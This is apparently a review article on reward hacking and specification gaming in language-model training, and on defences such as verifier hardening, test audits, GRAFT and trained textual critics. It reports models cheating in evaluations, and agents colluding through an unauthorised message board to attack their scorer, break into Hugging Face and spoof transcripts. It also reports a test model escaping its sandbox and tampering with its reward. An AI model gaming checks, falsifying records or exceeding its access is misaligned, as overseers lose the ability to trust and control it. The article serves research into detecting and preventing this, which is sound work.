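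The 6.5% starting point is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table, so it presumably includes other runs, such as chains or hard tasks. More importantly, the rules detect only known kinds of exploit, so an agent that switched to a new kind would look honest. Hardening also leaves the model's weights unchanged. With the leaked list removed, o3 extracted the identifiers honestly, but it had not been trained to ignore such a list in the next environment.

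### Newer models

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five newer models on cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, the agent must break into a simulated system, within a defined scope, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either out of scope or against the rules. A language-model monitor read each attempt, and researchers refined the monitor against cases they had identified by hand.

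*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated, at rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, over 475 runs each. These rates include failed attempts, and the monitor may have missed other attempts. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating.

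When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification. A monitor reading only the reasoning would probably miss the other 28%.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, calculated for each scenario and then averaged across scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models 8.0% and 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

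The average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The scores are also quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is unreliable, but its score is clearly far from Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

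Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what it counts as cheating. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad work, but it is quite different from writing a lookup table that passes five tests. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

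### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra come from tests that differ in too many ways to show that OpenAI nearly eliminated gaming in a few months. The newer model may well game less, but comparing these two numbers doesn't show that it does.

Studies report cheating as a fraction of different totals. If an agent passes 10 of 100 attempts and cheats only in 4 of those passes, it cheated in 4% of attempts but 40% of passes. The share of passes that involved cheating, called the hacked share, can be large even when cheating is rare overall. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Some of that gap may reflect differences in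 the models or the auditing, but the two percentages would differ even for identical behaviour.

Anthropic's coding agent stored answers on 2.1% of *EVILGENIE*'s sound problems and wrote heuristics on another 20.7%, so its rate of specification gaming is 2.1% if heuristics don't count as gaming and 22.8% if they do.

The choice of tasks can reverse how models rank. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was one of the two models that gamed least across the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but it hacked the most on the problems in *EVILGENIE* that were sound.

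How often an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing each agent in isolation would therefore give a much lower rate for the same model.

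Rates of specification gaming are safer to compare within one benchmark, where the tasks, definitions and detector stay the same. This makes Thaman's comparison of hardened and ordinary environments informative, even though neither rate would hold for other tasks.

### Agents and their scorer

The most serious known case of gaming in 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI agents being evaluated on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

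About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, reports that the agents developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats. About 700 took part in the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's reconstruction is that they did so to find out how the scorer was implemented.

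These agents put sustained effort into learning how the evaluation would score them, including outside their assigned task. A single incident can't show how common this is or whether training on outcome rewards caused it. Studies of reward-seeking test this more directly.

Thaman's rules and AISI's monitor both depend on records of what an agent did, so an agent that can falsify those records can also lower its measured rate of cheating. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

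## First view: repair the reward and the task

In the group of eight attempts at the working-days task, one real repair and two lookup tables passed the five tests, and each got an advantage of 1.29. Suppose the developers add hidden pairs of dates to the tests, so that both lookup tables fail. The repair then gets a reward of 1 and the other seven attempts get 0, so the repair's advantage rises to 2.65 and each lookup table's falls to −0.38. Training now pushes the agent away from the shortcut, although the developers have changed neither the model nor the training algorithm.

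The first view is that developers should keep a plain outcome reward and fix what it measures. A shortcut that the verifier rejects earns no reward, however often the agent tries it. A single pass-or-fail result also gives the policy few openings, whereas a critic adds another component that the policy can learn to exploit. Developers can also reuse a repaired test on the next model. However, it is hard to find the faults and fix them without rejecting valid solutions.

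### Rules about trains

The experiment by Helff and colleagues used puzzles in which a model has to find a rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives the direction of each train. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the directions. Here is a small invented case:

| Train | Cars | Direction | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train 0 | red, blue | east | Train 8 |
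| Train 1 | red | east | Train 5 |
| Train 2 | blue | west | Train 9 |
| Train 3 | green | west | Train 6 |

The intended answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The lax verifier checks only that an answer labels trains 0 and 1, but not trains 2 and 3, as eastbound. The intended rule passes, but so does "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", which lists the labels without explaining them.

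The stricter verifier renames every train and car, keeps their colours and other features, and applies the same answer again. Trains 8 and 5 have red cars and the other two don't, so the rule still passes. The list names trains 0 and 1, which no longer exist, so it sends no train east and fails. GPT-5 once wrote its list in the form of a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars, but this also fails because the cars are renamed.

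Renaming does not catch every wrong answer. If the red cars were also the only long ones, the rule "a train goes east if it has a long car" would pass both checks. That would be an honest mistake, and we could detect it only by testing the rule on new trains.

Helff and colleagues gave finished models 1,000 puzzles each. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 368 times and GPT-5 took it 4 times. GPT-5 mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but took it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high. The models trained without reinforcement learning with verifiers never took it, although the researchers had to presume how developers had trained the closed models.

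The training experiment doesn't depend on that presumption. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored both copies with both verifiers. In the lax run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the lax verifier's score kept climbing while the strict verifier's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero.

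Only the verifier differed between the runs, which is good evidence that the lax check caused the shortcut, but there was only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle. The strict verifier also supplied both the reward and the measurement in the second run, so it would not have detected a shortcut that still worked after renaming.

### Auditing the tests in a training set

A single renaming program repairs every train puzzle. Software tasks have no such general trick, so a curator, meaning whoever prepares tasks for training, has to examine the tests task by task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task comes with a reference fix. The procedure has four steps:

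1. An attacking model reads the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference fix. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. The curator runs the patches and keeps those that pass.
3. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The curator runs it on the reference fix and on each passing patch. If a patch behaves differently, the task counts as hackable.
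4. A model writes a new test against each exploit. The curator accepts it only if the reference fix passes and the exploit fails.

Claude Sonnet 4, used as the attacker, hacked 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked an average of 57.8% over three runs. One exploit checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside two of the tests.

The higher figure was measured with an excerpt of the reference fix shown, which an agent in training doesn't see. When Rajan withheld the excerpt, the rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes gives a rate of 21.8% with the excerpt shown.

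The checks against the reference fix mattered a great deal. An earlier version of the audit, without them, put the hackable share at 28.6% and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. But three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable passed only with the reference fix. The reported repairs were even less reliable. In one run, a model acting as judge rated seven hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. In another, 65 of 105 newly written tests (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Such tests harm training because they give an honest repair a reward of 0 and reinforce whatever else passes.

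Rajan then applied the method to attempts that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of the 873 attempts that the scripts could compare with the reference, reviewing models judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. No person labelled these cases. A wider search brought the total to 324 wrong fixes, and for 290 of them the procedure produced a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails.

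Repair can work on a large scale where a reference fix exists, but it is hard to finish. The maintainers of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found 23 still hackable. One exploit was a lookup table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

Models can do some of this work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks hackable and proposed having one model attack a verifier while another patches it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues moved the verifier into a separate sandbox, so that the agent could not tamper with it, and then ran such a loop. They kept a patch only if it passed a review, the patched verifier accepted known honest solutions,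 and a fresh agent could still solve the task.

The relatively weak GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked them. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its success rate when asked to solve the tasks honestly barely changed, from 93.1% to 91.2%. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, however, its attacks still succeeded 63.1% of the time. A policy in training usually can't read that code, but it can learn the same weaknesses from its many scored attempts.

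### Does a better test produce a better model?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, examined 17,861 software tasks from three public training sets. A plausible but wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 of them. They also rewrote the bug reports for 1,233 tasks whose tests required behaviour that the reports didn't mention. In comparisons where only the training data changed, removing faulty tasks and strengthening weak tests each raised scores on new problems. Stronger tests lowered scores on the training tasks, as one would expect if some wrong patches had passed the old tests.

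Stronger tests produced almost no gain in a smaller experiment. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistered a plan and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about 105 generated ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the model trained with the generated tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a likely upper limit of 0.75. The difference also stayed within the preregistered margin when the experiment was repeated with two other small models.

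Zhang audited every wrongly rewarded program from the first model and confirmed that about half were wrong; many of the others had failed because of faults in the stronger test suite. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, the model had already been writing them before training, and their share did not grow over 400 steps. This suggests that fixing the tests may help little when the errors are separate bugs and the model hasn't learned a general shortcut. The result doesn't contradict the findings of Helff and colleagues, whose model learned a shortcut that worked on every puzzle.

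### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described faulty training environments as "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour in the company's models. These are environments that a model can cheat in, or can't complete without cheating. The post followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has also pointed to its training environments as a source of similar problems.

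In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments.

By spring Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than they could vet them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them and set a common specification for rewards. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each had to pass a new review before it could return to training. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, and faulty environments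 stayed in use longer than they should have.

To see what happens without such repairs, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that its models had gamed or its reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not go as far, and neither did several public Claude models. This is strong evidence that leaving many such faults in place is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the April repairs helped, because the public models differ from the test model in other ways. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of the problem. In a later account of the incidents, it said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

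### Training shortcuts into removable parts

If some faults in the reward or task will always remain, a developer may want a monitor to flag attempts that use shortcuts. But if the developer subtracts reward from flagged attempts, the shortcuts that the monitor misses will receive the most reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from each attempt.

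GRAFT freezes the original weights and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Both are active while the model attempts a task. Training updates both adapters unless the monitor flags the attempt, in which case it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength, to reinforce the behaviour by about the same total amount. A flagged shortcut and an unflagged one earn equal reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to evade the monitor. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

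The remaining adapter has to work alone, so the method also trains it by itself on some separate tasks that offer no shortcut.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT with Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues. Their monitor caught every time the model replaced the test with one that always passes. It could not detect when the model removed the rule that each number may appear only once or swapped in an easier puzzle. When they penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts without being flagged.

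With GRAFT, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate of all hacking to 1.6%, below the model's starting rate of 4.7%. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, the model without that adapter solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. When the researchers skipped the routing but still deleted an adapter, hacking stayed at about 22%, so deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

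Training updates both adapters on the tricks that the monitor missed, so it is less clear why those tricks didn't end up in the retain adapter. On these puzzles, they probably hardly ever arose, because once the model passes most puzzles by replacing the test, another way of passing earns little advantage. Rarity can't fully explain the result, though. In some of six toy environments, a much smaller model kept using undetected tricks throughout training, and deletion still removed them. Ward and colleagues offer two further explanations but call their evidence for them limited.

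They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding attempts, half of which contained hacks, with only a fifth of the hacks labeled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, whereas the untrained model cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks under most of the methods they compared, so it is unclear how much the training helps in ordinary use.

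The reinforcement-learning tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters on single-response tasks, not agents that work for a hundred turns. The monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, and the researchers did not try language-model judges. They also chose environments in which penalties fail, without measuring how often that happens in practice. With GRAFT, if the complete model comes to produce only shortcuts, it stops generating the honest attempts from which the retain adapter could learn. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

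### Tasks without a full test

The main objection to this approach is that it requires someone to know what correct work looks like. Rajan's audit relies on a reference fix, and the train puzzles rely on a rule that must still hold after renaming. A market analysis or the redesign of a confusing web page has neither. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't supply the missing information, so it has to come from outside the record, for example from audits of some of the answers.

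Defenders can reply that many tasks have a full check, but that running it on every attempt takes too many resources. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to use a limited number of such checks. They start with the groups in which the fewest attempts pass, because a single attempt that passes by a shortcut gets the largest advantage there.

Li and colleagues also change the penalty for a caught shortcut, placing its reward as far below a failure as a pass is above one. In the group where one lookup table passes and seven attempts fail, suppose the full check catches the lookup table. Resetting its reward to 0 would make all eight rewards equal, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. Setting it to −1 instead changes the lookup table's advantage from 2.65 to −2.65, so training suppresses it.

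On programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, shortcuts made up about a quarter of attempts at the start. This method brought that share close to zero within about ten training steps in all three repetitions. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left the share between 36% and 52%. On the arithmetic puzzles, the method came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by checking every pass, while using 28% as many checks.

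The reply works for tests that take a long time, such as a slow simulation or an hour of expert review, if their results are reliable. It doesn't help with work that has no reliable test. GRAFT requires less, because its monitor only has to recognise some of the shortcuts, but what the forget adapter learns from those must generalise to the rest. For the market analysis, a developer can leave the task out of training or rely on the judgement of a reader, who may be able to point to a faulty paragraph without being able to write a test for it.

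## Second view: tell the agent in words what went wrong

A reader who points to a faulty paragraph in a market analysis shows the writer where to start, which a pass or fail can't do. People who hold the second view want agents to learn from comments like this. They object that outcome rewards discard most of what an evaluator knows.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose the agent makes an honest attempt at the working-days function. Its code counts the weekdays between two dates and then subtracts every public holiday in that period. In one of the five tests, a holiday falls on a Saturday. The code never counted that day but subtracts it anyway, so the answer is one too low and the attempt scores 0. A critic who read the code could identify the faulty step, the reason and the fix by writing, "The loop already skips weekends, so subtract only the holidays that fall on a weekday."

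A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when both results are equally likely. If one attempt in eight passes, each result carries 0.54 bits on average. If every attempt fails, the results carry none. A comment that points to one line of a 64-line function carries up to six bits, even without giving a reason. But bits measure how far a message narrows the possibilities, not whether it is true, so a comment that points to the wrong line carries just as many.

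*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the signal disappears. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on short programming problems, using GRPO with groups of four attempts. In 74% of the groups every advantage was zero, and the model barely improved for about 600 steps. Song and colleagues show in a simplified model that if a fraction ε of attempts pass, reliably estimating even one component of the update can take on the order of 1/ε attempts. That is about a thousand attempts for a task the agent passes once in a thousand tries.

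Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues for written feedback using the example of a judge scoring a cake. The judge likes the chocolate shavings and the ganache but wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker will have to bake many more cakes to find out about the cherries. Writing down the reasons for the score would take little extra effort because the judge has already thought of them, especially when one attempt by a research agent takes 5 to 30 minutes. According to the post, scoring every step wouldn't solve the problem, because a number still doesn't identify what went wrong, and per-step rewards are hard to design and prone to reward hacking.

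Song and colleagues tested the argument by replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, while keeping the rest of their training method the same. The model did worse on logic puzzles and mathematics, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. However, the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's knowledge.

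Critiques could also reduce gaming. In the group where one lookup table passes and seven attempts fail, training reinforces only the lookup table. Suppose a critique helps the agent turn the Saturday mistake into a working repair, and training counts the revised attempt in the group. The repair and the lookup table then each get an advantage of 1.73, so half of the reinforcement goes to the repair. This is probably the best reason to expect critiques to do more than raise scores, although the lookup table still gets its full reward.

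### Feedback that leaves the weights alone

An agent can use a critique without any training by reading it before its next attempt. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the agent write its own critiques. After a failed attempt, a language model read the record and wrote a short note about what to change. The agent kept up to three notes and read them before retrying the task. In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and failed after picking up the mug first. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its next attempt succeeded.

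In ALFWorld, a set of such household tasks written as text, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. Without the notes, it stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the method raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the notes were unhelpful, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds with no clear gain.

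For the programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and submitted its code once they passed. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and the method scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1% without it. The model wrote a note only when a test failed, so the notes couldn't help with wrong programs that passed. Those programs presumably contained ordinary mistakes, but a lookup table that passed the tests would get no criticism either. Song and colleagues' set-up has the same gap, since the exchange normally ends as soon as an answer earns full reward.

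Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of the notes and the tests separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 30, and the full method solved 34. With tests but no notes, GPT-4 solved 30. With notes but no tests, it solved 26, because it couldn't detect when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits. These differences are only four problems in each direction, but they suggest that the notes helped only when combined with a reasonably reliable check.

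*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses critiques to improve a piece of text, such as a prompt, a drawing written as code or the written formula of a molecule, without changing any weights. A language model proposes a new version of the best text so far, and an evaluator picks the better of the two and explains why. The explanation is added to a list whichever version wins, and the model reads the whole list before its next proposal.

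Lee and colleagues compare a critique to the slope of a function, which gives an optimiser a direction for improvement. An optimiser that can only compare values slows down badly as the number of variables grows, while one that uses the slope does not. They prove a version of this for critiques under idealised assumptions, but offer it as motivation rather than a guarantee, because real critiques are approximate and sometimes contradict each other.

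The Feedback Descent paper compared methods for improving Qwen3-8B's performance on four tasks, giving each method the same budget of attempts. Prompts from Feedback Descent averaged 62.4%, compared with 51.1% for training the model with GRPO and 61.3% for GEPA, an earlier method that also improves prompts through written reflection. In the molecule experiments, Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulations than a specialised reinforcement-learning method. That speedup is in improving the simulator's score, which is only a proxy for how strongly a molecule binds to a protein.

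Feedback Descent outperformed training on some tasks but not others. When Song and colleagues tested it on story writing, it scored 8.25 out of 10 against GRPO's 6.83. On logic puzzles it scored 5.5%, no better than the untrained model's 5.8%, while GRPO reached 37.3%. A better prompt may bring out an ability the model already has, but it seems unable to supply the reasoning these puzzles require.

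### Teaching a critic from expert examples

Asking an existing model for critiques is the easiest way to get a critic, but its advice may not be good enough. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a critic instead. They had GPT-4 critique an agent's proposed actions with access to an expert's run of the same task. Each critique covered whether the action contributed to the task, was possible and was efficient, and included a grade and a suggested revision. Yang and colleagues kept the critiques from runs that earned full reward and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write similar ones without seeing the expert's run.

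With the trained critic, the agent proposes five actions at each step, reads a critique of each, and then decides what to do. The table shows average scores across a simulated shop, a set of science experiments and a crafting game.

| Guidance during the task | Agent without task training | Agent trained on expert examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 51.66 |
| Numerical scorer | 23.64 | 56.08 |
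| The agent's own critiques | 10.19 | 34.13 |
| Critiques from GPT-4o | 32.28 | 54.04 |
| Critiques from the trained critic | 61.44 | 62.21 |

The numerical scorer is a useful comparison because it also learned from expert actions, but it can only rank the agent's five proposals, while the critic can suggest a sixth. Putting feedback in words wasn't enough, since the agent did worse with its own critiques than with none.

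The trained critic added 49 points for the agent without task training, but only 11 for the one that had already learned from expert examples. In the shop, it lowered that agent's score from 76.12 to 74.68. Much of the critic's feedback was probably the experts' knowledge in another form. Yang and colleagues also report drawing 350 of the training simulations from the science environment's test set, which may have inflated the scores there. They later trained the agent to make better use of the critiques.

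### Training a critic on what happens next

Expert runs are expensive, and many tasks have none. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, do without them. Their method, Caddie, judges a critique by whether the agent succeeds after reading it:

1. A frozen agent, whose weights never change, starts a task and works up to a randomly chosen step, for example any of the first ten.
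2. The critic reads the record so far and writes 16 separate critiques, each with an analysis and advice for the next steps.
3. The training program restores the same situation 16 times. Each time, the agent reads one of the critiques and continues to the end of the task.
4. The final outcome, 1 or 0, becomes that critique's reward. The program compares the 16 rewards as GRPO does and updates only the critic.

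All 16 continuations start from the same situation, so the differences between them come from the advice and chance. An agent using the trained critic decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

Polezhaev and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as both the agent and the critic. On MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several passages, the trained critic raised the agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. The same critic before training raised it to only 23.3%, and the much stronger Kimi K3 raised it to 29.1%. A critic trained on ALFWorld raised the success rate there from 23.8% to 49.7%.

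The advice also helped agents that the critic had never worked with. It raised Kimi K3's success rate on MuSiQue from 38.6% to 51.0%. The advice was less reliable on new tasks. On a set of web-search questions, advice from one of the two critics trained on MuSiQue lowered a larger Qwen model's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

Training the agent by reinforcement learning, without a critic, gave 49.7% success on MuSiQue, slightly better than the untrained agent with its critic. A new critic, trained with the improved agent frozen, then raised success to 63.6%. This is good evidence that critics can add to outcome training, but not that feedback in words works better than numerical rewards. Polezhaev and colleagues write that such a comparison would need matched procedures and computing budgets.

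### Critics that learn along with the agent

Caddie's agent stays fixed while the critic learns. If the agent is learning too, a correct critique can still fail to help because this particular agent doesn't know how to use it. Singh and colleagues address this by training the agent and the critic on the same reward. The agent answers a question, the critic comments, the agent revises its answer, and a verifier scores the revision.

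Call the critic's weights φ and the agent's θ, and let J(φ, θ) be the average reward of the revised answers. For each critic there is an agent θ\*(φ) that makes the best use of it. The aim is to find the critic with the highest J(φ, θ\*(φ)), so one optimisation problem sits inside another, which is why the method is called bilevel. In practice, Singh and colleagues maximise

J(φ, θ) + λ [J(φ, θ) − J(φ, θ\*(φ))].

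The bracket is zero if the agent already makes the best use of the critic, and negative otherwise. The number λ sets how much that shortfall counts.

With a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy after revision was 35.4% when neither the agent nor the critic had been trained this way. Training only the critic gave 38.0%, and training only the agent, with a fixed reminder to think carefully in place of critiques, gave 39.6%. Training both gave 41.8% without the bracketed term and 46.6% with it. A language-model judge also rated the full method's critiques the most precise and usable.

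An agent's mistakes also change as it learns, so a critic suited to the early ones may be little use later. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure at early, middle and late stages of training, and found that the common causes shifted. In their method, ECHO, the critic reads an attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques. The agent makes a new attempt after each critique, and both models learn from the results.

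The critic's reward depends on the score before the critique, s, and the score after it, s′:

ln[(1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1)].

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. This encourages the critic to keep looking for small faults in work that is nearly right.

Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 over four sets of agent tasks when trained with ECHO, up from 70.6 with GRPO. Freezing the critic, with everything else unchanged, removed much of the gain. On the science experiments, the agent scored 68.6 with the frozen critic, below the 79.1 it scored with GRPO, which has no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent followed outdated advice too closely.

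### When the critic learns from the outcome check

These methods rely on critiques carrying more information than a score, but Caddie, the bilevel method and ECHO all train the critic on scores. Caddie's critic gets one bit of training signal from each continuation. Its earlier training gave it a good deal of knowledge about language and code, but the new training rewards any advice that gets the agent past the verifier.

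Suppose a critic trained this way writes eight critiques of an unfinished attempt at the working-days task. Six explain how to handle holidays, and the agent then passes the five tests half the time. The other two recommend storing the five expected answers, and the agent then always passes. Averaged over enough continuations, each critique about holidays gets a reward of 0.5 and each critique that recommends cheating gets 1. The mean is 0.625, so after normalization the advice to cheat has an advantage of 1.73 and the honest advice has −0.58. Training would suppress the useful advice because the shortcut makes the agent pass more often.

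Polezhaev and colleagues observed something similar. When they trained a critic on mathematics problems, after a few hundred steps it began to supply whole solutions for the agent to copy. They show that the reward favours this, because a correct solution that the agent always copies earns 1, and a hint that leaves room for error cannot earn more. They think such copying is less applicable to tasks that require further searches or actions, but they do not rule it out. A critic trained on MuSiQue, with instructions not to answer the question, still sometimes dictated answers on other tasks. On a web-search question, it advised the agent to return a particular paper's title, which the agent had already found.

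The dictated title was correct, so this wasn't specification gaming. But the case suggests that instructions about a critic's role are a weak safeguard when the reward depends only on the outcome. Five stored answers are also easier for an agent to copy than a long derivation.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward is underspecified, the critic may learn to exploit quirks of the evaluator, and the agent may then do the same. ECHO's critic sees the score of the attempt it comments on, which could make such quirks easier to find. In one set of search tasks, the scorer was very sensitive to format, and they attribute the fast early gains to the critic's ability to correct formatting errors quickly. Advice about formatting may be good, but it raises the score without improving the research.

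Yang and colleagues' expert-taught critic is better placed, because GPT-4 could compare each action with an expert's. But the filter on its training data still favours critiques that lead to a pass, so it would discard a critique that steered the agent away from a shortcut if the honest attempt then failed.

The main experiments in these papers measure success rates, accuracy or the apparent quality of the feedback, and none tests whether a critic learns to recommend shortcuts. The closest measurement is Shinn and colleagues' count of wrong programs that passed the model's own tests, which doesn't separate shortcuts from mistakes. Researchers could probably test this by training a critic with Caddie's method on tasks with a known loophole, such as the arithmetic puzzles with an editable test, and counting how often it directs the agent to the loophole.

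## How critiques are trained into an agent's weights

An agent that uses Caddie needs a critic's advice each time it does a task. To do without the critic, developers have to change the agent's weights so that its first attempt is as good as the one it would make after a critique.

Practice at revising does not reliably improve a model's first attempts. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on pairs of attempts, one before a critique and one after, and rewarded both. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, the model's first attempts succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a model trained without critiques. On one other puzzle, this training raised first-attempt success from 12.5% to 95.0%, but on most tasks it made little difference.

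Several methods use self-distillation from feedback, which trains a model that hasn't seen the critique to imitate the same model when it has read the critique.

### Scoring the same attempt twice

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the task. The teacher is the same model with feedback added to its prompt. The teacher writes nothing new, and the training program only computes how probable it would have found each token of the student's attempt. One training step runs as follows:

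1. The student makes a group of attempts at a task.
2. The program collects feedback on each attempt. This can be an error message, the input of a failed test, or another attempt from the group that passed.
3. At every position in the attempt, the program computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with the feedback in the prompt and once without.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the student's probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

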